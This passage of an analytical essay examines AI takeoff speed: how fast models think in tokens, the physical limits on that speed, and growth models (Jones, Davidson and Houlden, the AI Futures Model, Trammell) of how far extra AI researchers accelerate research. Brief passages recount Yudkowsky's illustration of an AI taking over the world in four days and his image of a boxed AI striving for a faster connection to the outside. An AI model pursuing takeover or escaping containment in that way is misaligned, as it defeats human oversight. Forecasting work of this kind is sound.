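Other leading models are slower. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* says the new service is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 70 and 150 tokens per second. Smaller models can run faster than GPT-5.6 Sol. Cerebras reports over 1,200 tokens per second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, an OpenAI coding model, and Willison recalls demonstrating Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 in 2024. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just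 Got Faster* advertises a new system with up to twice the speed per wafer. If GPT-5.6 Sol doubled in speed, it would produce 1,500 tokens per second.

Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. In tests by Cerebras, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard version, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. By Amdahl's law, a 14-fold gain in token speed would produce these smaller speedups if other activities, such as running tools, had originally taken about 12% and 8% of the time, respectively. Those shares would be smaller if the model didn't always reach its top speed. Even so, OpenAI reports that its researchers, who often launch experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, are starting to fit several such rounds into a working day.

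### Converting tokens into human time

How many times faster than a person is 750 tokens per second? The answer depends on what counts as the same amount of thinking.

One way to compare the model's thinking speed with a person's is to count words. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, the model produces around 560 words per second. A person speaks at about 2.5 words per second, so if people think in words at the speed of speech, the model is about 225 times faster. But people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may need many words to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. If the model needed ten times as many words as a person, it would be only about 22 times faster.

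Counting the tokens that a piece of work requires gives a better comparison. Chan and colleagues, in their estimate of OpenAI's possible workforce, equated a researcher's eight-hour day with about 500,000 tokens. At 750 tokens per second, a model could write that many in 11 minutes, about 43 times faster than the researcher. At the standard speed of 54 tokens per second, it would need two and a half hours and be only three times faster. This comparison accounts for the model's wordiness, but it assumes that the model writes the tokens in a single sequence, that its work is as good as the researcher's, and that nothing else causes a delay.

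A machine can also run day and night, so at 43 times human speed it could get through a year of 250 working days in about two days. This is a large advantage for purely mental work, such as proving a theorem, and it would let a single AI doing research finish long chains of reasoning within a takeoff lasting months.

### The case for much faster minds

Older arguments about takeoff involve far larger speedups. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats time, meaning the ability for events to happen one after another, as an economic resource. On this view, the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mostly because of a long series of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones. A machine that could make such a series of discoveries faster would have something like the advantage of an older civilisation.

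Human brains are poorly equipped for long sequences of steps. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times per second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row. Yudkowsky cites this limit, which neuroscientists call the "hundred-step rule". Computers can carry out far more steps in a row. If people had made one remark every five seconds for the last 150,000 years, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out 10¹⁴ operations one after another in a day.

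In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. It needn't have any insight that a person couldn't reach with enough time. In Bostrom's illustration, a system running ten thousand times faster than a human mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

One objection Yudkowsky considers is that the first advanced AI might think slowly even while using much of the world's computing power, which would make it hard to speed up without new chips. He grants that this could happen, but replies that an AI with such wasteful algorithms would have more to gain from improving them. The evidence so far favours his reply, since leading models already write faster than people and a change of hardware sped one of them up 14-fold. But fast hardware is scarce, so a company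 might be able to run only a small part of its AI workforce at the highest speeds.

The other objection is that fast thinking is of little use without fast ways to observe and act. Yudkowsky concedes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited by their researchers' thinking, since otherwise they would keep the instruments running. AI research is a mixed case by this test, because the chips keep running experiments after the researchers go home.

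If instruments became the bottleneck, a sensible organisation would invest in faster ones. Building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so Yudkowsky accepts that this could delay an AI during a rapid takeoff. The paper compares such an AI to a high-speed human civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, which would do everything it could to get a faster connection. One hope was that an AI able to predict how proteins fold could soon design molecular machines. Specialised AI systems now predict protein structures well but have not led to such machines, although Yudkowsky was describing a far more general AI.

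In the same paper, Yudkowsky drops an earlier prediction that AI researchers would benefit from chips that sped up at an accelerating rate. By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer thought hardware speed would be an important continuing source of gains in an intelligence explosion. Processors had barely become faster at serial work since 2004. Yudkowsky still expected "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" at some point, with much of the speed coming from better algorithms.

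### Clock rates and thought

The largest estimates of AI thinking speed come from dividing a chip's clock rate, around a billion ticks per second, by a neuron's firing rate, around a hundred per second, which gives a speedup of ten million. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI that takes over the world in four days complains about waiting 20,000 subjective years for a delivery of proteins, which implies a speedup of nearly two million. At the 43-fold speed calculated above, four days would give an AI about two years' worth of working hours.

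Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that dividing one rate by the other is a mistake because a chip does nothing useful in one clock tick. On NVIDIA's A100, fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and multiplying even tiny tables of numbers takes 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model needs about 200 of these in a row to produce one token, which takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks. At that rate, the model produces 50 tokens per second.

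Erdil concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By one estimate the brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil preferred to compare total computation, because a slow, capable model can finish a hard task sooner than a fast, weak one.

One reply in the post's comments was that the correction also applies to brains, since neither a single neuron firing nor a single tick is a thought. It is fairer to compare serial steps of roughly similar size. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 layers, it would complete 72,000 layer steps per second at its top speed, compared with about a hundred steps per second in the brain. That ratio of about 700 is closer to the estimates based on words and tasks than to ten million.

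An engineer who works on hardware for running AI models replied that the limits Erdil described belong to shared, general-purpose hardware. In principle, a manufacturer could build a separate multiplier for every weight in a model, so that each layer would take only a few clock ticks. The engineer estimated that this could run a brain-like network about a million times faster than the brain, but that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need around 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. The engineer added that companies wouldn't build such hardware, because they earn more from slower machines that many users share. A desktop processor also uses about 100,000 times as much power per cubic centimetre as a brain does. Both arguments show that physics leaves room for much faster thought, but they are weak evidence about a takeoff that starts from existing chips, because someone would have to build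 the faster machine first.

Others proposed comparing how long humans and AIs take on tasks that both can do. One commenter estimated that, on this measure, the language models of the time ran at 10 to 100 times human speed. Erdil objected that by this logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4, and that systems tend to slow down as their work becomes more general and difficult. Chess fits this pattern, since in 1997 an ordinary computer could match the best players only if it had far more time than they did. For takeoff, the relevant tasks are those of AI research, and the 43-fold estimate is an attempt to measure speed on them. That estimate could fall if harder research needed much longer reasoning.

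### The speed of light across a machine

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. This sets a physical minimum on the time per token. In the exchange with the engineer about dedicated hardware, Erdil considered a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, which would be over a kilometre across. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so such a chip could complete at most about 300,000 coordinated steps per second. The engineer answered that designers would divide the machine into many small chips with separate clocks, but data would still have to travel between them.

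The floor depends on how wide the machine is and how often a signal has to cross it. If a model needs 200 exchanges per token, as in the worked example, and each exchange involves at least one crossing, the limits are as follows.

| Width of machine | Time for light to cross | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.3 nanoseconds | 1,500,000 |
| 10 metres | 33 nanoseconds | 150,000 |
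| 100 metres | 0.33 microseconds | 15,000 |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 1,500 |

Real signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and often have to make a round trip, so practical speed limits would be lower. Even so, today's machines are much slower than physics allows. In the 2 microseconds that the worked example allows for an exchange, light could travel 600 metres, but 64 chips fit in a few cabinets. Nearly all the delay comes from switches and software. Davies and colleagues mention a specialised computer, Anton, that passed data from one chip to the next in 50 nanoseconds.

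Developers can also reduce the number of crossings or tokens. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern lists ways to do both, such as merging layers, training models to reason in fewer words, inventing terser programming languages and wiring a model's weights permanently into a chip. Gwern guesses that together they might cut the time for a short programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Some of these changes would make the model less capable, and a chip with fixed weights couldn't run the next model, which is a serious drawback when models improve quickly.

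Making the machine smaller shortens the distance signals travel but also concentrates its heat. Gwern quotes the programmer John Carmack, who imagines a tightly packed supercomputer giving off a gigawatt in a swimming pool of circulating coolant. Light crosses a 25-metre pool in about 80 nanoseconds, so with 200 exchanges per token the limit would be around 60,000 tokens per second. At that speed, a model could write the 500,000 tokens of a researcher's working day in about eight seconds.

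## How takeoff models count many researchers

A company that can't make its AI researchers much faster can still run more of them. How much this shortens a takeoff depends on how well the research can be divided among them. Most forecasters model this with a formula that economists developed for human research, in which each extra researcher helps, but less than the one before.

### The standard model

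Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a chip can do with it, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

improvement in *A* per unit of time = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and at lower values it less than doubles it. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ *L*^λ *A*^(−β). With β = 0.5, once the software is four times as good, a workforce of the same size improves it at half the percentage rate.

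When AI does all the research, better software means a larger workforce. If *C* is the stock of chips, then *L* = *C* × *A*, and substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate of *A* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

On fixed chips, only *A* changes, and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the whole infinite series takes about 15 months. With β = 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and growth slows down.

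Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, *r*. Fully automated progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, as in the accelerating example, where it is 1.2. Some papers instead use *r* for the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for *A*'s improvement. That exponent is 1 + λ − β, or 1.1 in the same example. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β, but their values generally differ elsewhere.

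The size of λ also matters when *r* stays the same. Halving λ and β to 0.3 and 0.25 leaves *r* at 1.2, but each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last, and the series takes 29 months. A harsher penalty therefore slows an explosion without preventing it, if the difficulty of finding ideas also rises more slowly.

### Headcount and speed

With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers do ten times as much research. With λ = 0.4, fifty times as many do only about five times as much. The table shows how steeply the required workforce rises as λ falls.

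| λ | Research from 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 times | 27 times |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 46 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 6 times | 316 times |

Under this formula, enough researchers can produce any speedup. Doing ten years of research in a month means going 120 times faster, which at λ = 0.5 takes 14,400 times as many researchers. Doing it in a minute takes about 28 trillion times as many. Real projects can't be sped up without limit, because some steps have to wait for others. In the earlier example of a project with a million hours of work and a depth of 1,000 hours, going from a thousand workers to a million could at best halve the time, whereas the formula with λ = 0.5 gives a 32-fold speedup. A power law may describe research well at the team sizes people have tried but fail far outside that range,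 which is why Trammell proposes a ceiling on how much effort research can absorb.

Thinking faster avoids the penalty, because nobody has to divide the work differently. A team whose members all think fifty times faster supplies fifty times the research labour, while fifty times as many people at the old speed would supply only seven times as much at λ = 0.5. Modellers who separate the two therefore apply the exponent only to headcount:

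labour = speed × number^λ

This can also change the threshold for acceleration. If better software only made existing copies faster, the penalty would not apply, and progress would accelerate whenever β was below 1. In practice, software improvements also add copies and make them more capable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) might yield a thousand times as many copies, each four times as fast and considerably more capable. At λ = 0.5, ignoring the gain in capability, that supplies 126 times the labour. If the same 4,000-fold gain had come entirely as extra copies, it would supply half as much, or 63 times the labour.

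### Davidson's models

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has built or helped to build three of the best-known models. The first, from 2023, used λ = 0.7 and covered improvements in chips, rising investment and the gradual automation of research. It is now mainly of historical interest. In a March 2025 Forethought report, Eth and Davidson looked at software alone and examined whether *r* was above 1. They judged that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which suggests that *r* is above 1.

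Davidson and Houlden's simulation, published that August, estimates how large an explosion would be. It begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. (On the earlier estimate based on tokens per working day, the fastest AI service of 2026 already exceeds that speed.) Experiments also need computing power, so the simulation adds it as a second input:

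growth rate of software ∝ labour^α × compute^(1−α) × *A*^(−β)

In the median case, α is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. Having 30 times as many copies makes progress 2.8 times faster, because the exponent on headcount is α times λ, or 0.3. Running them 30 times faster makes progress 5.5 times faster, because the λ penalty doesn't apply to speed and the exponent is 0.5. Together they give a factor of 15. The same 900-fold increase in raw labour would give a factor of less than 8 if it came entirely from headcount, and 30 if it came entirely from speed.

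Davidson and Houlden compared this with other estimates. Five AI researchers they surveyed expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. The typical answer was 5, which corresponds to 10 times faster software progress if software accounts for half of all progress. When the researchers estimated separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

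In the median case, most of the speed-up comes from that initial jump. With α in the model, progress accelerates when αλ is above β. Their median values are 0.3 and 0.25, so *r* is again 1.2. At these values, software would have to double about 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before its rate of progress doubled. Davidson and Houlden also make *r* fall as software approaches a limit, so in the median case progress starts to slow after software has improved by a few factors of ten. But even with no further acceleration, an eightfold jump that lasted a year would produce eight years of software progress, which they count as four years of overall progress.

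They give a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of overall progress into one year, and 40% that it would do so in four months. For ten years of progress, the figures are about 20% and 10%. The simulation's ultimate limit is on software quality, and they place that limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point. The basic version sets no minimum time for a research step, although a variant makes some allowance for retraining.

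### When computing power runs short

Davidson and Houlden combine labour and compute using a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the same kind of formula to convert an increase in code into an increase in research. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding, and AI lets them produce ten times as much code but no more of anything else. The formula gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the research. By Amdahl's law, they would work only 1.8 times faster, and could never do better than double however much code AI produced. Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether extra code can replace other work, for instance by letting researchers build five prototypes instead of debating which one to build.

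Both answers are special cases of a more general formula that METR also considered, known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For labour *X*, compute *Y* and a labour share *s*, it is

output = (*sX*^ρ + (1 − *s*)*Y*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This becomes Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches 0 and Amdahl's law at ρ = −1. In the following table, labour and compute have equal shares, and compute stays fixed. The changes in labour are what remains after any parallelization penalty.

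| ρ | A hundredth of the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times slower | 10 times faster | No limit |
| −0.155 | 15 times slower | 6.7 times faster | 88 times faster |
| −0.4 | 26 times slower | 3.9 times faster | 5.7 times faster |
| −1 | 51 times slower | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |

Small changes in ρ greatly change the values on the right-hand side of the table, which represents takeoff conditions, but have much less effect near present conditions, where data might be available.

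The penalty can also apply to experiments. The growth equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines labour and compute with a CES formula, then raises the result to the power λ. In this model, a laboratory learns less from a hundred experiments run at once than from a hundred run in sequence, for the same reason that a hundred researchers do less than one researcher working a hundred times faster.

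Evidence on how far labour can replace compute comes mostly from asking people. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, well below the 0.5 in Davidson and Houlden's median case, which suggests compute matters less than they assume. But the interviewees were imagining a modest change from how they work now. Their answer is poor evidence about a company with 900 times the labour, which would already have adopted most of the methods that save compute.

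The historical evidence is also ambiguous. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because new hardware lets researchers try algorithms they otherwise couldn't. If so, that source of ideas would run out if the hardware stayed fixed.

### Slow corporations

The company of slow, mediocre researchers that a commenter described to Newman resembles the "slow corporations" thought experiment, which Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland explored in 2025. In Davidson and Houlden's version, a leading laboratory keeps its chips but has 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. The model's formula determines how far the laboratory's slowdown can be used to predict the effect of a larger, faster workforce.

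In a Cobb-Douglas model, the two changes affect progress by the same factor in opposite directions. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the slow laboratory would progress 15 times more slowly and the automated one 15 times faster. This symmetry disappears when ρ is negative. Someone confident that a hundredth of the labour would make progress 26 times slower could therefore reach very different conclusions about the effect of a hundred times the labour. Progress would be 26 times faster if ρ is 0 and labour has a larger share, but only about four times faster if ρ is −0.4 and the shares are equal.

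Defenders of the analogy reply that today's mixture of people and chips isn't special. In a world where all computation ran at one operation every ten seconds, an economist who believed in ρ = −0.4 would conclude that modern chips, with 10¹⁵ operations per second, could make AI progress only about four times faster. The real figure would be far higher. The economist would have wrongly assumed that returns to an input must collapse just above the amount people happen to have.

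The record since 2012, when the neural network AlexNet transformed image recognition, seems to support this reply. Since then, the compute available for experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If compute and labour could not replace each other and compute was the bottleneck in 2012, then labour should be the bottleneck by now, and adding more of it should help greatly.

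That inference is weaker, however, if the experiments that matter most are close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson and Houlden observe that those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't run many more of them than before. Compute for such experiments may therefore be as scarce as ever. The thought experiment is most useful for checking claims that researchers hardly matter. It can't show how high the ceiling is, because studying a slower company doesn't tell us at what point extra labour would stop helping a faster one.

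### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, a more detailed model that the *AI 2027* team released in December 2025, applies separate penalties to several kinds of parallel work.

1. For each type of coding task, the model adds human and AI labour. It then combines the tasks with ρ = −2, so the tasks with the least labour hold back the total.
2. It raises total coding labour to the power λ = 0.5. The result is "serial coding labor", which expresses a larger workforce as a faster one. Ten thousand times as many coders count as the original team working a hundred times as fast.
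3. It combines serial coding labour with computing power for experiments, using ρ = −0.155. Compute has its own penalty, an exponent of 0.65, so a hundred times the compute counts as twenty times as much.
4. It multiplies the result by research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. At the median setting, the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of a typical one.
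5. The product is research effort. It enters Jones's equation without a further penalty, since the earlier steps have already applied one.

Improving taste therefore helps more in the model than adding coders. Doubling taste doubles research effort, while the exponent removes most of the value of extra coders and the shortage of compute then limits them further. Lifland and the other forecasters expect taste to drive any software explosion. If each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste, then on fixed chips the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*m*−β), and better taste alone accelerates progress when *m* is above β. This is the standard condition with *m* in place of λ.

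In the median case of the December model, taste alone doesn't produce acceleration. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. In the earlier *AI 2027* model, each doubling took around 30% less time than the last, and *r* was about 2. The new model gives a 38% chance that taste alone would produce acceleration. The forecasters based the estimate on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other skills, so it depends on taste improving in a similar way.

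The forecasters measured takeoff from an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of five years and a 26% chance of less than one. Lifland's own forecast was faster, with a median of two years and a 30% chance of less than one, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip-making and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had a median of a year and a half.

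In an update the following August, the AI Futures Project began to simulate training runs explicitly, which made its predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, also worried about serial bottlenecks that an idealised model would miss. His forecast adds a 25% chance that the step from automated coding to AI better than top experts at almost everything takes at least six months. Few takeoff forecasts acknowledge a serial limit so directly, though both numbers are guesses.

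By November, progress was already faster than the forecasters' model had predicted. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance.

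Because of the penalties, speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 takes a lot of extra labour. If half of progress comes from extra compute, which AI isn't speeding up, software progress must be 2.4 times faster. By Davidson and Houlden's median values, that takes about 18 times as many researchers, or researchers who think nearly six times as fast. Either AI already supplied that much extra labour, or its labour contributed more than the formulas allow. The forecasters looked for the cause in both the settings and the structure of their model and reached no firm conclusion.

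Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a match to a smaller speedup in May made the dates later, because it ruled out the most explosive runs. Most of their simple extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. The agreement between methods makes the forecast less dependent on λ, but extrapolating a trend over one year can't reveal a delay that would appear only at much higher speeds.

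### What the data can measure

The usual estimates of *r* come from comparing two growth rates. Suppose software has improved at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers has also grown steadily. In Jones's equation the growth rate stays constant only if λ times the growth of labour equals β times the growth of software. Dividing one by the other gives

*r* = λ/β = growth of software / growth of labour

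If software doubles twice for every doubling of the workforce, *r* is 2. Forecasters know more about *r* than about λ because they can estimate the ratio *r* = λ/β from steady growth, but not λ and β separately. For example, λ = 0.8 with β = 0.4 would produce the same growth record as λ = 0.4 with β = 0.2.

Epoch AI's best data are on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Measuring effort by the number of tests, Epoch estimated an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, though the true value could be above it. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older fields of software, the median estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate and none was clearly above the threshold. Epoch's estimate for the whole US economy was about 0.25, so software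 seems to give unusually high returns.

The median *r* of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation involves a good deal of judgement, because only the number they started from is a direct estimate. That number was Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 to count gains in ability as well as efficiency, then raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after initial training. They then reduced it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines on which to discover new algorithms, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen before full automation arrived. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from progress that soon fizzles out to explosive acceleration.

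The adjustment for larger machines is still in dispute. Some algorithms save little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones, so part of past software progress may have depended on growing hardware. Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026) accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion on fixed chips. He guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before the size of their training runs has changed much. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

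Measuring λ directly would require a sudden change in the number of researchers while everything else stayed the same. This rarely happens in laboratories, so the values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 are closer to informed guesses than to measurements. Davidson and Houlden's range for the combined exponent αλ is correspondingly wide, from 0.15 to 0.6. Doubling the rate of progress by adding researchers takes about a hundred times as many at the lower end of that range and about three times as many at the upper end.

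Even a good estimate for people might not apply to AI systems. Human teams lose effort when two groups make the same discovery, when colleagues misunderstand each other, and when everyone has to wait for a result. AI copies might largely avoid misunderstandings by sharing their internal states directly, which Davidson and Houlden guess could improve learning efficiency by a factor of 3 to 10. But identical copies might duplicate each other's ideas more often than people do. Neither change would shorten the wait for a result. A single exponent for all three losses doesn't distinguish better coordination, which could remove only the first two, from a shorter chain of steps, which would reduce the wait.

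### A few very fast copies

Davidson argues that if the penalty is severe, a company can use its chips to run fewer AI researchers at much higher speed. The harsher the penalty, the more valuable this becomes. A company that makes its researchers 14 times faster gains overall if it keeps more than one in 196 of them at λ = 0.5, or more than one in 733 at λ = 0.4.

Whether trading researchers for speed is worthwhile depends on how many researchers must be given up for a given speedup. Under Steinhardt's rule, a company could replace a million researchers with 8,000 who each work 25 times faster. The smaller group would supply 3.6 times as much labour at λ = 0.4 and 2.2 times as much at λ = 0.5, but 15% less at λ = 0.7.

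More generally, suppose the chip time needed per token rises with the speed of the copy raised to the power *c*. On fixed chips, making each copy *v* times faster cuts the number of copies by a factor of *v*^(1+*c*). Labour is multiplied by *v*^(1−λ(1+*c*)), so it increases only if λ is below 1/(1 + *c*). The earlier evidence on how much chip time extra speed requires gives very different thresholds.

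| Price of speed | *c* | Faster copies pay if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's rule | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic's fast mode in February 2026 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Erdil's estimate for small changes | 3 | 0.25 |

Davidson's reply therefore works at the usual values of λ if Steinhardt's rule holds, but not at the prices customers have been charged. A company that paid six times as much per token for copies 2.5 times as fast could run only a fifteenth as many on the same budget, and at λ = 0.5 it would lose about a third of its labour. A company running its own researchers might give up fewer copies for the same speed, because prices include profit and reflect hardware designed to serve many users at once.

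The reply is stronger for work that can't be divided at all. For that work, λ is effectively zero and extra copies contribute nothing, so a company should use its chips to make copies faster until the hardware reaches its limit. After that, its remaining chips can only run more copies or more experiments. Fast copies also have to wait for experiments, so a researcher who thinks 25 times faster experiences a two-week training run as nearly a year.

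## Whether parallel research has a ceiling

In the standard growth equation, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast for any constant λ above zero. In a real laboratory, however, once there are enough researchers, an extra one might have nothing useful to do until somebody else finishes.

This matters because much of the case for a fast takeoff rests on the quantity of labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, predicts that research labour would surge once the total cognitive labour of AI systems is similar to that of people, bringing a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. The paper predicts smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments,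 such as drug development, and larger ones in fields where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, such as computer science. AI research needs both reasoning and experiments.

### Beyond the range of the data

Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States grew a hundredfold over seven decades. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years. An AI company would then have far less time than universities and companies had to work out how to organise the extra researchers.

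Their worked example of an explosion extrapolates a long way. It uses averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which imply that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and by then the workforce has grown several hundredfold.

A λ of 1.40 also implies that a thousand researchers working side by side achieve 16,000 times as much as one, far more than one researcher would achieve by working a thousand times faster. This is hard to believe. The estimate probably also reflects something else, such as the growth of computing power over the same years, so it is poor evidence about how finely researchers can divide their work.

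Chan and colleagues accept that the standard models may fail when the amount of research labour is extremely large, because economists have tested them against growth of only a few percent a year and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Chan's co-authors include Davidson and Eth, who argued that AI software could improve explosively. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects progress to become literally infinite, and adds that a formula can be useful over a wide range before it breaks down. Both sides can therefore agree that a ceiling exists, but they disagree about whether a takeoff would reach it early enough to matter.

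### Trammell's ceiling

In July 2026 Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, proposed a way to include the ceiling in the models. In the robot factory described earlier, extra engineers can't double productivity in ten minutes, but an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Better robots might later let them rebuild the factory much faster. The ceiling therefore depends on the available tools and can rise as they improve.

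Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers anything that helps people or machines divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project. Whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them together, then determines how much research gets done:

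effective input = min(raw input, the most that parallelization technology can absorb)

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and its tools and methods could keep up to 50,000 usefully busy. It then gains 20 million AI researchers of the same quality. With λ = 0.5 and no ceiling, progress would be 141 times faster. With the ceiling, the laboratory can use only 50 times as many researchers as before, so progress is seven times faster. Better tools that raised the ceiling to 5 million would make progress about 70 times faster than at the start, without any more researchers.

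The sudden cut-off is a simplification, since the value of extra researchers in a real laboratory would probably decline gradually. But the model explains why past data may be misleading. Trammell thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, past growth rates contain little information about the ceiling, because research rarely reached it.

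### Three cases

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result holds, including any explosion.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
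3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

A small change to the standard growth equation shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose the AI workforce is already larger than the ceiling, and the ceiling doubles φ times whenever software quality, *A*, doubles once. The useful workforce is then proportional to *A*^φ instead of *A*, and

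growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λφ−β)

Progress accelerates if φ is above β/λ, which equals 1/*r*. Below that level, the ceiling rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so *r* is 1.2, and assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of software (φ) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
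|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | The infinite series ends after 15 months |
| 0.9 | 97% | The infinite series ends after 37 months |
| 0.83 | 100% | Software doubles every month indefinitely |
| 0.7 | 106% | Progress gradually slows down |

With these numbers, parallelization technology has to improve almost as fast as the software. A higher *r* lowers the required rate. In Chan and colleagues' example, *r* is about 1.4, so progress would accelerate as long as the ceiling doubled more than 0.72 times per doubling of software.

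So if *r* is below 1, software progress on fixed inputs won't explode, with or without a ceiling, but if *r* is above 1, it might explode or might not. Trammell argues that in the second case forecasters also need to know how quickly research into parallelization produces results.

A fast takeoff is still possible in the third case. Software that doubled in quality every month would be about 4,000 times better after a year, even if the doubling time never shortened. In the first year or two after AI takes over research, the initial height of the ceiling may therefore matter more than how quickly it rises. A laboratory that could immediately use a hundred times as many researchers might make years of progress before it needed better ways to coordinate them.

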